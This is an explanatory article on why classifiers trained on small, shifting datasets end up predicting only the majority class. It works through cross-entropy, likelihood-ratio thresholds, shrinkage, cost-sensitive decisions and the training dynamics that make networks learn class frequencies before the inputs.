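# Why neural networks trained on small, nonstationary datasets collapse to predicting the majority class

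## What it means for a classifier to collapse to the majority class

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a day of market data "price will rise" or "price will fall". A neural network becomes a classifier through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of labeled past examples. Majority-class collapse is a training failure in which the network gives all or nearly all inputs the label that was most common among the training examples. It is a familiar outcome when there are few examples and the process that produces them keeps changing, as in financial markets.

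Suppose a dataset has 200 past records, each with a handful of measurements and one label, which is A for 120 records and B for the other 80. A network trained on these records can get 60% of the labels right by predicting A every time. That accuracy can look like modest success on a hard problem until someone checks the individual predictions, but the network would score the same if the measurements were blank.

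*Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained to predict whether a working adult in California earned more than $50,000 a year, using survey records that language models had turned into lists of numbers. With one of these language models, 34 of 96 settings of a simple neural network gave a single label to all or nearly all the people in both California and Puerto Rico. A fully collapsed network's accuracy equals that label's share of the test data, and in Puerto Rico, where one income class far outnumbers the other, the collapsed networks looked like some of the best. Because the shift was between places, not over time, the experiment is better evidence that accuracy can hide a collapse than of how a changing process causes one.

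Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, reveals a collapse that overall accuracy can hide. In the running example, the network scores 100% on A and 0% on B, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a similar example with stars. Giving every star the majority label yields an accuracy of 0.744 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, while a network that works scores 0.974 and 0.960.

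### From an input to a label

The network passes a record's measurements through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. Most networks also add constants, called biases, which are the same for every record. Biases let a network produce an output even when nothing from the input reaches the last layer.

The network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any number, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a record gets logits of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, which add up to 4.81, so the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. The predicted label is the class with the higher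 probability, which with two classes means a threshold of 0.5. Choosing a label discards information, since a probability of 0.51 for A and a probability of 0.99 for A both become "A".

Training usually minimizes a loss called cross-entropy, which for one record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the record above is an A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If it is a B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The loss is zero when the true label's probability is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss over the records, and it does not use accuracy.

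### The best prediction that ignores the input

Now suppose the network had to give every record the same probabilities, *q* for A and 1 − *q* for B. With 60% A's and 40% B's, the average loss would be

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.4q = 0.6(1 − q), or q = 0.6. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this is the minimum, and the loss there is 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673.

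*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this prediction the optimal constant solution, meaning the single output that minimises the average training loss without using the input. Under cross-entropy, its probabilities equal the class frequencies in the training set, for any number of classes. Under squared error, it is the average of the targets. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) gives this squared-error form and shows that networks pass through the optimal constant solution early in training.

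Giving each class a probability of 0.5 on every record produces a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, so knowing the class frequencies lowers the loss by only 0.020, to 0.673. Any further improvement has to come from the measurements. A network that gave A a probability of 0.9 on every record would make the same predictions as one that gave it 0.6, with the same 60% accuracy, but its loss would be 0.984. Cross-entropy therefore pushes a network that has no useful information from the measurements towards a probability of 0.6 for A, which reflects the class frequencies and no knowledge of the individual record. The threshold then turns that probability into a prediction of A for all 200 records.

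### Constant decisions and constant outputs

Two networks that always predict A can still produce very different scores. The table shows invented scores from two such networks on the same five records. One network's scores vary from record to record, while the other's are flat.

| True label | Varying scores: probability of B | Label at threshold 0.5 | Label at threshold 0.38 | Flat scores: probability of B | Label at threshold 0.5 | Label at threshold 0.38 |
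|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | A | A | 0.40 | A | B |
| A | 0.34 | A | A | 0.40 | A | B |
| B | 0.39 | A | B | 0.40 | A | B |
| A | 0.42 | A | B | 0.40 | A | B |
| B | 0.47 | A | B | 0.40 | A | B |

At the usual threshold, where a record needs a probability of at least 0.5 to count as B, both networks label three of the five records correctly. At a threshold of 0.38, the network with varying scores labels four correctly, while the one with flat scores labels every record B and gets two right. Because its scores are flat, the second network can only label all the records A or all of them B, whatever the threshold.

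The network with varying scores has a constant decision, meaning that it gives every input the same label even though the scores differ. The flat network has a constant output, meaning that the scores themselves are the same, so its decision is constant too. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is the same for both networks, but the loss is 0.597 for the varying scores and 0.673 for the flat ones. AUC, the chance that a random B gets a higher score than a random A, also differs. It is 0.83 for the varying scores (five of the six possible pairs are in the right order) and 0.5 for the flat ones. The distinction matters because the two problems need different repairs. Moving the threshold may fix a constant decision. A constant output can only be fixed by different training or different data, because the scores contain no information about the record and adjusting them afterwards can't add any.

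Both conditions occur in practice. *Q-PhotoMarket* (Marchisio, Siraj and colleagues, 2026) trained thousands of small networks, each containing a simulated optical quantum circuit, to predict whether an asset would gain more than a set amount by the next day. About half the days were positive when the required gain was zero, but only 20–34% were when it was 1%. At 1%, a common result was that every predicted probability stayed below 0.5, so every day got the majority label. The paper flags a network as collapsed when it labels fewer than 2% or more than 98% of cases positive, a workable definition of "nearly all". It notes that AUC may remain meaningful in this state, but the median AUC across its configurations was close to 0.5, so many of these networks barely ranked positives above negatives and a better threshold would have helped them little.

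*The Limits of Complexity* (2026) reports on an LSTM, a network for sequences, trained to predict market returns from investor flows. It predicted the average return every time, so its predictions had a standard deviation of exactly zero. This is regression, where the target is a number instead of a class, but the average is the best constant prediction under squared error, just as the majority class is the best constant prediction for accuracy. The paper attributes the result to a signal too weak to learn from. That is plausible, but zero spread alone doesn't establish that cause, because it would also occur if training had stalled and nothing from the input reached the output.

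In an intermediate case, the model's scores vary, but the variation doesn't help distinguish the classes. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion of Social Sentiment* (2026) compares several networks trained on 2,146 rows of price and sentiment data. On the six-hour task, one baseline predicted "down" almost every time and caught only 9% of the upward moves. On the three-hour task, a model predicted "up" almost every time and caught 91% of them, with an AUC of 0.494. The paper describes that AUC as an inverted ranking, but 0.494 is so close to 0.5 that "no ranking" seems the safer description. Changing the threshold could make such a model's predictions more mixed, but it could not make the model better at separating upward moves from downward ones.

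### What "small" and "changing" mean

Whether a dataset is small depends on how well its measurements separate the classes and how many weights the network has to set. Two hundred records are plenty if one measurement separates A from B cleanly, but few if each measurement only shifts the odds a little, and fewer still if the network has thousands of weights. The Bitcoin training set was more than ten times the size of the running example and was still small in this sense. Change over time reduces the useful data further. If only the latest 50 of the 200 records resemble the present, only a quarter of the dataset is useful.

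Nonstationary data are data whose distribution changes over time. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the homely example of a product recommender that works all winter and goes on recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. What has changed can differ from case to case, and the usual way to sort the cases starts from probabilities. Write X for the input and Y for the label. As *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, their joint distribution factors in two ways:

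P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and holds its partner fixed.

- Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the relation of label to input, stays the same. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs starts to receive cartoons of them. A cat is still a cat.
- Label shift changes P(Y), the class frequencies, while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but patients who have it show the same symptoms as before.
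- Concept shift changes P(Y|X) itself. The same description of a person's work gets a different job title ten years later.

Label shift directly affects a collapsed network's performance because the network has learned only the class frequencies. Suppose the next 200 records contain 80 A's and 120 B's. The accuracy of a network that always predicts A drops from 60% to 40%. Its constant prediction of 60% for A and 40% for B, which was optimal for the earlier records, now gives an average loss of 0.754 per record, higher than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for each class.

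Concept shift can be invisible without fresh labels. In the textbook chapter's extreme case, all the labels swap while the inputs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone. Real processes can mix all three kinds of shift. The change can also fall in the middle of the 200 training records, so that the older and newer halves come from different distributions.

### Other failures with similar names

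"Collapse" is an overworked word in machine learning, and a reader who searches for it will mostly find papers about something else.

Neural collapse is nearly the opposite of collapse to the majority class, in which the output becomes constant and no longer distinguishes the classes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with equal numbers of examples per class, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer features (the numbers from which the network computes its logits) gathered at the average for their class, and the class averages moved as far apart as possible. As this happened, inputs of the same class became nearly indistinguishable, the classes stayed distinct, and performance on new images improved.

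Minority collapse is more closely related to majority-class collapse. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analyses a simplified network with several large classes and several small ones. Once the imbalance passes a critical ratio, the small classes merge, and the network gives them equal probabilities on every input. It may still tell the large classes apart. Minority collapse requires at least two small classes, so it can't occur in the running example, which has only one.

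Model collapse usually refers to generative models, which produce text or images instead of labels. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines it as a process over generations of models, in which each model's output pollutes the training data of the next. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. Majority-class collapse, by contrast, can happen in a single training run on entirely real records.

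The term "model collapse" has no settled definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers, some of them in conflict. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the term only for generative models and distinguish it from neural collapse. Mattioli and colleagues use it for classifiers that predict a single class. This is majority-class collapse when the predicted class is the most common one in training.

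### Where the 200 A's can come from

Several different faults can produce the same 200 A's. The measurements may contain too little information to improve on predictions from the class frequencies alone. Networks tend to learn those frequencies before they learn anything about the inputs, so a network may have learned only the frequencies if training ends too soon. Optimisation can stall, or heavy regularisation (penalties and other restraints against overfitting) can make the scores nearly the same for every input. Changes in the data can weaken or cancel the link between inputs and labels, and careless updating on newer data can make a working network collapse. These causes can act together, and accuracy is 60% whichever of them is responsible.

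## Why weak evidence favours the majority class

Predicting A for all 200 records can give the fewest errors even when the measurements carry information about the label. Suppose the only measurement is the answer to a yes/no question, and the answer is "yes" for 60 of the 120 A's and 48 of the 80 B's. The answer is informative, because "yes" is more common among B's (60%) than among A's (50%). But the 108 "yes" records contain 60 A's and 48 B's, and the 92 "no" records contain 60 A's and 32 B's, so A's are the majority in both groups. The probability of B is 0.35 after a "no" and 0.44 after a "yes". Both are below 0.5, so predicting A gives the fewest errors whatever the answer.

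The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this kind of counting the "minimum error rule". Its example is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. For each number of rings, the rule picks whichever sex is more common among the snails with that many. The best guess does change in this example, from male to female at nine rings, but many guesses are still wrong because the two sexes have similar ring counts.

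### The likelihood-ratio rule

The same rule works for any measurement *x*. To make the fewest errors, predict B when B is the more probable label given *x*, that is, when P(B|x) > P(A|x). Bayes' rule gives P(B|x) = p(x|B) P(B) / p(x), and the same for A. The p(x) cancels from the two sides, which leaves

p(x|B) / p(x|A) > P(A) / P(B)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more common *x* is among B's than among A's. The right side is the imbalance ratio, which is 120/80, or 1.5, in the running example. No other rule makes fewer errors on average, because this one picks the more probable label for each record.

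In the yes/no example, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a "yes" and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a "no". Neither exceeds 1.5, so the best rule never predicts B. The threshold rises as the classes become more imbalanced. With 95% A's, a measurement would have to be more than 19 times as common among B's as among A's for B to be the better guess.

Psychologists faced this problem with the tests that clinicians used to classify patients. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They added that published work almost never reported the base rates, so readers could seldom check whether a test met this standard.

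### Two overlapping bell curves

Most measurements are numbers, not yes/no answers. Suppose the measurement follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, a mean of 0 for A's and a mean of 0.2 for B's. The height of a bell curve with mean *m* is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2), so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

x²/2 − (x − 0.2)²/2 = 0.2x − 0.02

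The best rule predicts B when this exceeds ln 1.5, or 0.405, which happens when *x* is above 2.13. Only 1.7% of A's and 2.7% of B's have an *x* that high. The rule predicts B for 2.1% of records and is correct for only about 52% of them. Its accuracy is 60.08%, compared with 60% for always guessing A, so the best possible use of the measurement gains one extra correct label in about 1,300 records.

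The table repeats the calculation for other differences between the means, keeping 60% A's and 40% B's.

| Difference in means | Predict B when x is above | Share of records labeled B | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.10 | 0.002% | 60.0% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 2.13 | 2.1% | 60.1% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 20% | 62.8% | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 32% | 70.5% | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 38% | 84.6% | 0.92 |

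At a difference of 0.1, the best rule predicts B about once in 40,000 records. A test on a few hundred records would therefore look like total collapse, even though nothing had gone wrong in training. AUC is still above 0.5 because the scores vary even when the predicted class doesn't. At a difference of 0.2, the correct probability of B ranges from about 0.31 to 0.49 for the middle 95% of class A records. These scores rank records slightly better than chance, but almost none exceeds 0.5.

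Combining weak measurements can improve accuracy. If 25 independent measurements each differed by 0.2 between the classes, the best combination would separate the classes by 0.2 × √25 = 1.0, and accuracy would rise to 70.5%. But the network has to learn that combination from the data, and 200 records may not be enough.

### What 200 records can reveal

So far the rule has used the true means. A network has to estimate them, and the difference between the average of 120 A's and the average of 80 B's has a standard error of

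√(1/120 + 1/80) = 0.144

The true difference is 0.2, so in 95% of samples the estimate lands between about −0.08 and 0.48. In about 8% of samples it has the wrong sign, and B's appear to have the lower values. A network that learned this reversed difference would rank new records backwards, with an AUC of 0.44. With 25 such measurements, about two would have the wrong sign. If drift leaves only the latest 50 records (30 A's and 20 B's) representative, the standard error doubles to 0.289 and the chance of a wrong sign rises to 24%.

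Overestimates also reduce accuracy. If the midpoint between the means is right, an estimate of 0.48 lowers the threshold for B from 2.13 to about 0.94. The rule then predicts B for nearly a fifth of records and is 58.8% accurate, which is worse than always guessing A. Any estimate above about 0.25 puts the threshold low enough to make the rule less accurate than always guessing A, and more than a third of samples give an estimate that high.

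### Why held-out loss favours shrinkage

Practitioners usually choose between versions of a model by held-out loss, the average cross-entropy on records not used for fitting. When the evidence is this weak, held-out loss is lower for a model that relies less on its own estimates.

The log-odds of B rise by 0.2 for each unit of *x*, as the likelihood-ratio formula shows. Suppose a model estimates this slope from the 200 records and then multiplies its estimate by a factor *c* between 0 and 1. At *c* = 1 it uses the estimate in full. At *c* = 0 it ignores the measurement and outputs the class frequencies. For small slopes, the average held-out loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by approximately

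0.12 × [0.2² (1 − c)² + 0.144² c²]

where 0.12 is half of 0.6 × 0.4. The term with 0.2² is the price of discarding a real effect, and the term with 0.144² is the price of keeping sampling noise. (The model also has to estimate the class frequencies, but that cost is about the same for every *c*.) The excess loss is 0.0048 at *c* = 0 and 0.0025 at *c* = 1. It is lowest, at 0.0016, when *c* = 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.144²), or about 0.66.

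So the best fit shrinks the estimated effect by a third, which makes B labels much rarer. If the estimate were exactly 0.2, shrinking it to 0.13 would raise the threshold for B from 2.13 to about 3.2 and reduce the share of records labeled B from 2% to about 0.1%. The held-out loss would still be lower, on average, than without shrinkage.

Each useless measurement that a model fits without shrinkage adds about 0.0025 to the held-out loss. Fitting one alongside the useful measurement brings the total to 0.0050, slightly worse than the 0.0048 from ignoring both. With ten useless measurements, the unshrunk fit does much worse than predicting the class frequencies.

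The right amount of shrinkage is unknown, however, and hard to estimate from a small sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, estimated a shrinkage factor for a model that predicted patients' blood pressure. With 262 patients, the average estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of those patients, the average was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21. The smaller sample was therefore compatible with shrinking each effect by more than half or not shrinking it at all.

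In a small dataset, a single record can determine how strong a penalty is chosen. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues showed this in *To tune or not to tune* (2021) using ridge logistic regression, a simple classifier with a penalty on large weights. The penalty doesn't apply to the intercept (the equivalent of a bias), so a strong penalty pulls every prediction towards the observed class frequency. They compared two datasets of 100 records that differed only in the outcome of one record, and chose the penalty by leaving out each record in turn and predicting it from the rest. This procedure selected the weakest available penalty for one dataset and the strongest for the other, which shrank the weight to 0.06. Two methods that needed no tuning estimated the same weight at 0.55 and 0.65. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the procedure often chose a penalty at one end of the range or the other.

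Both studies tested conventional regression models on data that did not change over time, so they show how small samples distort tuning, but not how often networks collapse. The arithmetic of noisy estimates still applies to networks. As Šinkovec and colleagues note, a cut-off of 0.5 gives most records the more frequent label when the classes are unbalanced, and shrinking predicted probabilities towards the class frequency makes this more likely.

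### When a network memorises instead

A flexible network with little regularization may fit the noise instead of defaulting to the majority class. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment that replaced all the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks still learned to reproduce every training label.

On new inputs, such a network may reproduce the proportions of the training labels instead of always predicting the majority class. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image network to tell animals from objects after relabeling 30% of the cats as objects. Calling every cat an animal would still have been the most accurate policy, since 70% of them carried that label. But the network, trained until it made no errors on the training set, called roughly 30% of new cats objects, as if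 it were drawing labels at random in the training proportions. In a separate test with unbalanced classes, several kinds of classifier reproduced the class frequencies on new images, even those that got 41% of the images wrong.

Suppose a network did this with the 200 records, and its measurements carried no information about the class. It would randomly predict A for 60% of new records and B for 40%. It would be right when both the prediction and the truth were A (0.6 × 0.6) or both were B (0.4 × 0.4), for an accuracy of 52%. These predictions would look more reasonable than predicting A every time, but they would be eight percentage points less accurate.

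Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured whether memorising noisy labels helps a network predict labels on new images. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, some of which had corrupted labels. As the networks memorised the wrong labels, their predictions on the training images carried increasing information about which wrong label each image had. On held-out images with freshly corrupted labels, that information stayed near zero.

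Memorising noise doesn't always ruin predictions, though. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learners that all fitted their noisy training labels almost perfectly. A single decision tree had an error rate 13.1 percentage points above the best possible, while a random forest, which averages many trees, was only 0.5 points above. The tree did worse because its predictions for new inputs would change more if it were trained on a fresh sample. The comparison used 4,096 training records and no neural networks. For networks, *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) describes an intermediate case, where an image network trained on noisy labels did not approach the best possible predictor as its training set grew.

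A network trained on 200 records with weakly predictive measurements may collapse to the majority class or scatter its predictions across classes, depending largely on how strongly its training is regularized.

### When a missed B costs more

The argument for always predicting A assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is often false. If B means a tumour, missing one is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, and a classifier that never predicts B is useless however accurate it is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that when both kinds of error are equally harmful, ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by average harm per prediction. They argue that this condition rarely holds, but their survey of papers from 2024 found that more than half of those from two major conferences used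 accuracy.

Unequal costs change the rule in a simple way. Let a false alarm (predicting B for an A) cost 1, a missed B cost *r*, and a correct prediction cost nothing. For a record whose probability of being a B is *p*, predicting B costs 1 − p on average and predicting A costs *rp*. Predicting B is therefore cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

or, in terms of the likelihood ratio, when p(x|B)/p(x|A) > 1.5/r. With equal costs this gives back the usual threshold of 0.5. If a missed B costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2.

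Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be optimal to act on the less probable class. In his example, a bank decides whether to approve a card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 transaction only if it is above about 40%.

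The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the costs or the class frequencies; only the threshold it has to clear does. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) uses this to adapt a classifier when either of them changes. Class reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its class, also moves the threshold, but during training instead of afterwards. Either way, the threshold formula depends on accurate probabilities. If a network gives records a 0.3 probability of being B's, but the share that are B's isn't about 30%, the formula won't give the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

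In the bell-curve example with a difference of 0.2, suppose a missed B costs 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. The best rule now predicts B whenever *x* is above 0.1, which is true for 49% of records. Accuracy drops to 54%, but the average cost per record falls from 0.60 to 0.55. So the objection is right that a constant decision can discard useful information in the scores.

But if a missed B is weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold moves to −3.37 and the best rule is again nearly constant, now predicting B for all but about three records in 10,000. By the 98% cut-off that Marchisio and colleagues use, the best rule in this example avoids collapse only when a missed B is weighted between 1 and about 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. The range is narrow because about 96% of records have a likelihood ratio between 0.66 and 1.5.

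## Why class frequencies are learned before the inputs

When the evidence is weak, the class frequencies can be the best available prediction. But networks also learn them first on easy problems, where the inputs separate the classes well.

### The gradient on an output bias

Most networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how fast the average loss would rise if that weight increased, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest case is an output bias, a constant that the last layer adds to one class's logit.

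Write *z* for the logits and *p* for the probabilities. The loss on a record whose true label is *t* is

−ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The slope of this with respect to the logit of class *k* is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 if *k* is the true label and 0 otherwise. The bias adds directly to the logit, so it has the same slope. The average over the training set is

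gradient on the bias of class k = mean predicted probability of k − frequency of k

Suppose the network starts by giving both classes a probability of 0.5 on all 200 records. Each of the 120 A's contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the gradient on A's bias, and each of the 80 B's contributes +0.5. The average is −0.1, so the bias rises, without any use of the measurements, until the mean predicted probability of A reaches 0.6.

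A weight that multiplies a measurement has a smaller and noisier gradient, because each record contributes its error multiplied by its measurement. The bell-curve measurement has a mean of 0 for A's and 0.2 for B's. Among A's it is negative as often as positive, so their contributions cancel. The B's contribute an average of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, less than half the size of the bias's gradient, and with 200 records the sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.035. About 106 of the 200 records push this weight in the right direction, compared with 120 for the bias.

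Once the bias has moved far enough to give every record a probability of 0.6 for A, the loss on A's has dropped from 0.693 to 0.511, the loss on B's has risen from 0.693 to 0.916, and every B is labeled A.

The bias has a larger gradient than the weight, but that alone doesn't mean it is learned first, because it also starts further from its final value. In a single-layer network with standardised inputs, the bias and the weight cover about the same fraction of their distance in the same time, but adding hidden layers changes this.

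### How hidden layers delay the measurements

With one hidden layer, an input affects the output through a product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out. Both usually start small. The gradient on each is proportional to the other, so both change slowly until they have grown. The output bias is not multiplied by another weight, so it changes quickly from the first step.

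Rubruck and colleagues analyse this in linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Such networks can compute only simple functions, but their training has exact formulas. The correlations between inputs and targets split into independent patterns, called modes, and each mode has a strength, called its singular value. Under squared error, the network's response *a* to a mode grows as

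a(t) = (s/d) / [1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) exp(−2st/τ)]

where *s* is the singular value, *d* is the variance of the inputs along that mode, a₀ is the starting response and τ sets the time scale (here, one divided by the learning rate). Because *s* appears in the exponent, the network learns strong modes sooner. The response reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/(d·a₀) − 1)

The table applies this to the bell-curve measurements, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting response of 0.001. The target is 1 for a B and 0 for an A, and the measurements are shifted to have an overall mean of zero, so *s* is 0.24 times the difference between the class means.

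| What the network is learning | Steps to half the final value |
|---|---|
| Output bias | 69 |
| Measurement with a difference in means of 2.0 | 570 |
| Measurement with a difference in means of 1.0 | 1,100 |
| Measurement with a difference in means of 0.2 | 4,000 |

After 1,000 steps, this network would have learned the class frequencies almost perfectly but only about 5% of the effect of the weakest measurement. Without the hidden layer, every row of the table would show about 70 steps or fewer. So weak evidence takes longer to learn, as well as being less useful once learned.

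A first-layer bias works like an extra input that equals 1 for every example. It affects the output only through the later weights, so it lacks the head start of an output bias, but the network still tends to learn to use it before the measurements. Rubruck and colleagues prove that when the data are symmetric enough, the constant mode has the largest singular value. Every example adds to this mode, whereas a pattern that distinguishes some examples from others gets contributions of both signs.

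The proof covers only linear networks with squared error, so the evidence for ordinary networks is experimental. Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and faces. In each case, the average output moved towards the optimal constant solution before the network learned the task. In the test closest to the running example, one digit was twice as common as the other, and the result held for both squared error and cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the outputs happened to start near the class frequencies, but training still moved them closer. People who spent three days learning which plants grew on which planets showed a similar early bias towards the most common answers.

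Removing the bias terms eliminated this phase in linear networks but not in convolutional ones, because pictures of digits share features that act like a constant input, such as a dark background and bright strokes near the middle. When the researchers copied each class of digit to a separate region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, the networks without biases stopped moving towards the constant solution.

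Tables of numbers can have a shared component too. For example, a price that always lies between 90 and 110 is nearly constant. Subtracting the average removes this component from the inputs, but hidden layers can bring it back. ReLU, the most common nonlinear step, replaces negative values with zero, so a hidden unit's average output is positive unless it outputs zero for every example.

### Untrained networks that already favour a class

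The running example started from equal probabilities, but many real networks don't. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) passed photographs of cats and dogs through untrained convolutional networks. Networks that used tanh, a nonlinear function symmetric around zero, and averaged neighbouring values usually labelled about half the photographs "dog". Networks that used ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, usually gave nearly all the photographs the same label, and which label it was depended on the random starting weights.

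ReLU units have positive average outputs. Each class's logit is a sum of these outputs multiplied by random weights, so each logit has its own average level that doesn't depend on the particular input. If the gap between those levels is large compared with how much the logits vary from one input to another, the network predicts the same class for nearly every input.

Francazi and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks and random data, the bias appears exactly when the hidden units have non-zero averages. Max pooling and inputs that aren't centred on zero can create the bias, and extra depth can amplify it but not create it. They also found the bias in several modern image architectures and in a pretrained network with a new, untrained output layer, a common setup when examples are few. The bias also depends on where the network normalises, or rescales, its internal values. According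 to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), normalising after ReLU gives a nearly neutral start, while normalising before it preserves or strengthens the bias.

Cross-entropy training normally corrects an initial bias toward one class early. If an untrained network gives one of ten equally common classes a probability near 1 on every input, the gradient on that class's output bias is very large, about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, observed this correction in a 50-layer image network that started in almost exactly that state. During the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the average probabilities moved to about 0.1 for every class, while accuracy stayed low for longer, so the network learned the class frequencies before it learned to use the images.

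Correcting the initial bias can take a long time. In experiments by Francazi and colleagues, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it, and their accuracy improved only as the bias shrank. This is because the bias limits accuracy. If two classes are equally common, a network that gives 90% of inputs the same label can be at most 60% accurate.

The correction can also fail. Pellegrino and colleagues tried a loss that ignores any example whose label the network gives a probability of 0.1 or less, on the theory that such examples are probably mislabelled. Examples from the nine other classes then contributed almost nothing to training, and the initially favoured class stayed dominant for all 20 epochs. The result comes from one architecture and one dataset, but the dataset was balanced, so class frequencies cannot explain why the network kept favouring one class. A network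 that labels all 200 records B, when most are A's, may have the same problem.

### When the majority's gradient outweighs the minority's

The rise in the loss on B's from 0.693 to 0.916 is an example of what Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call the minority initial drop. Their analysis splits the gradient by class. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on A's and B's, so that a training step moves the weights by −η(g_A + g_B), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on B's changes by

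−η g_B · (g_A + g_B) = −η |g_B|² (1 + C cos a)

where *C* is the length of A's gradient divided by the length of B's, and *a* is the angle between them. The loss on B's therefore falls only if 1 + C cos a is positive.

Suppose 90% of the records are A's and each record contributes about equally, so that *C* = 9. Then cos *a* must be above −1/9, so the angle must be below about 96 degrees. The two gradients don't interact at 90 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the classes makes the predictions for B's worse. For the loss on A's, the ratio is 1/9 and the condition holds at any angle. With the 60:40 split of the running example, *C* is about 1.5 at the start and the limit is looser, at 132 degrees.

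For an output bias alone, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because raising the bias of A lowers the loss on every A and raises it on every B. The loss on B's therefore rises whenever *C* is greater than 1. To this extent, the move to the class frequencies and the minority initial drop are the same event.

Francazi and colleagues trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1, using all the training data at every step. Within the first epoch, the network labelled every example as the majority class. It began to learn the minority class only after the majority's gradient had shrunk enough for the minority's gradient to influence training. The researchers expect this delay to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio.

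They then changed the algorithm to divide each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two. This makes *C* equal to 1, so both losses can fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed. With this change, the drop disappeared. After about 200 epochs, when the ordinary network had not yet begun to learn, the network with normalised gradients already performed better than the ordinary one did at any point in 3,500 epochs. The test set contained equal numbers of both classes, so the improvement did not come from rewarding majority predictions.

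The same fix didn't work with small batches. Most training estimates the gradient at each step from a batch of a few dozen examples, and the random error in a class's average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of its examples in the batch. A batch of 20 from data with a 9:1 ratio typically has 18 A's and 2 B's, so the gradient for B's is three times as noisy. Dividing it by its length makes it as long as the gradient for A's but leaves it pointing in the wrong direction. The lost progress is approximately proportional to the square of the noise, so it is about nine times as large for B's. With batches of eight, about 43% contain no B's.

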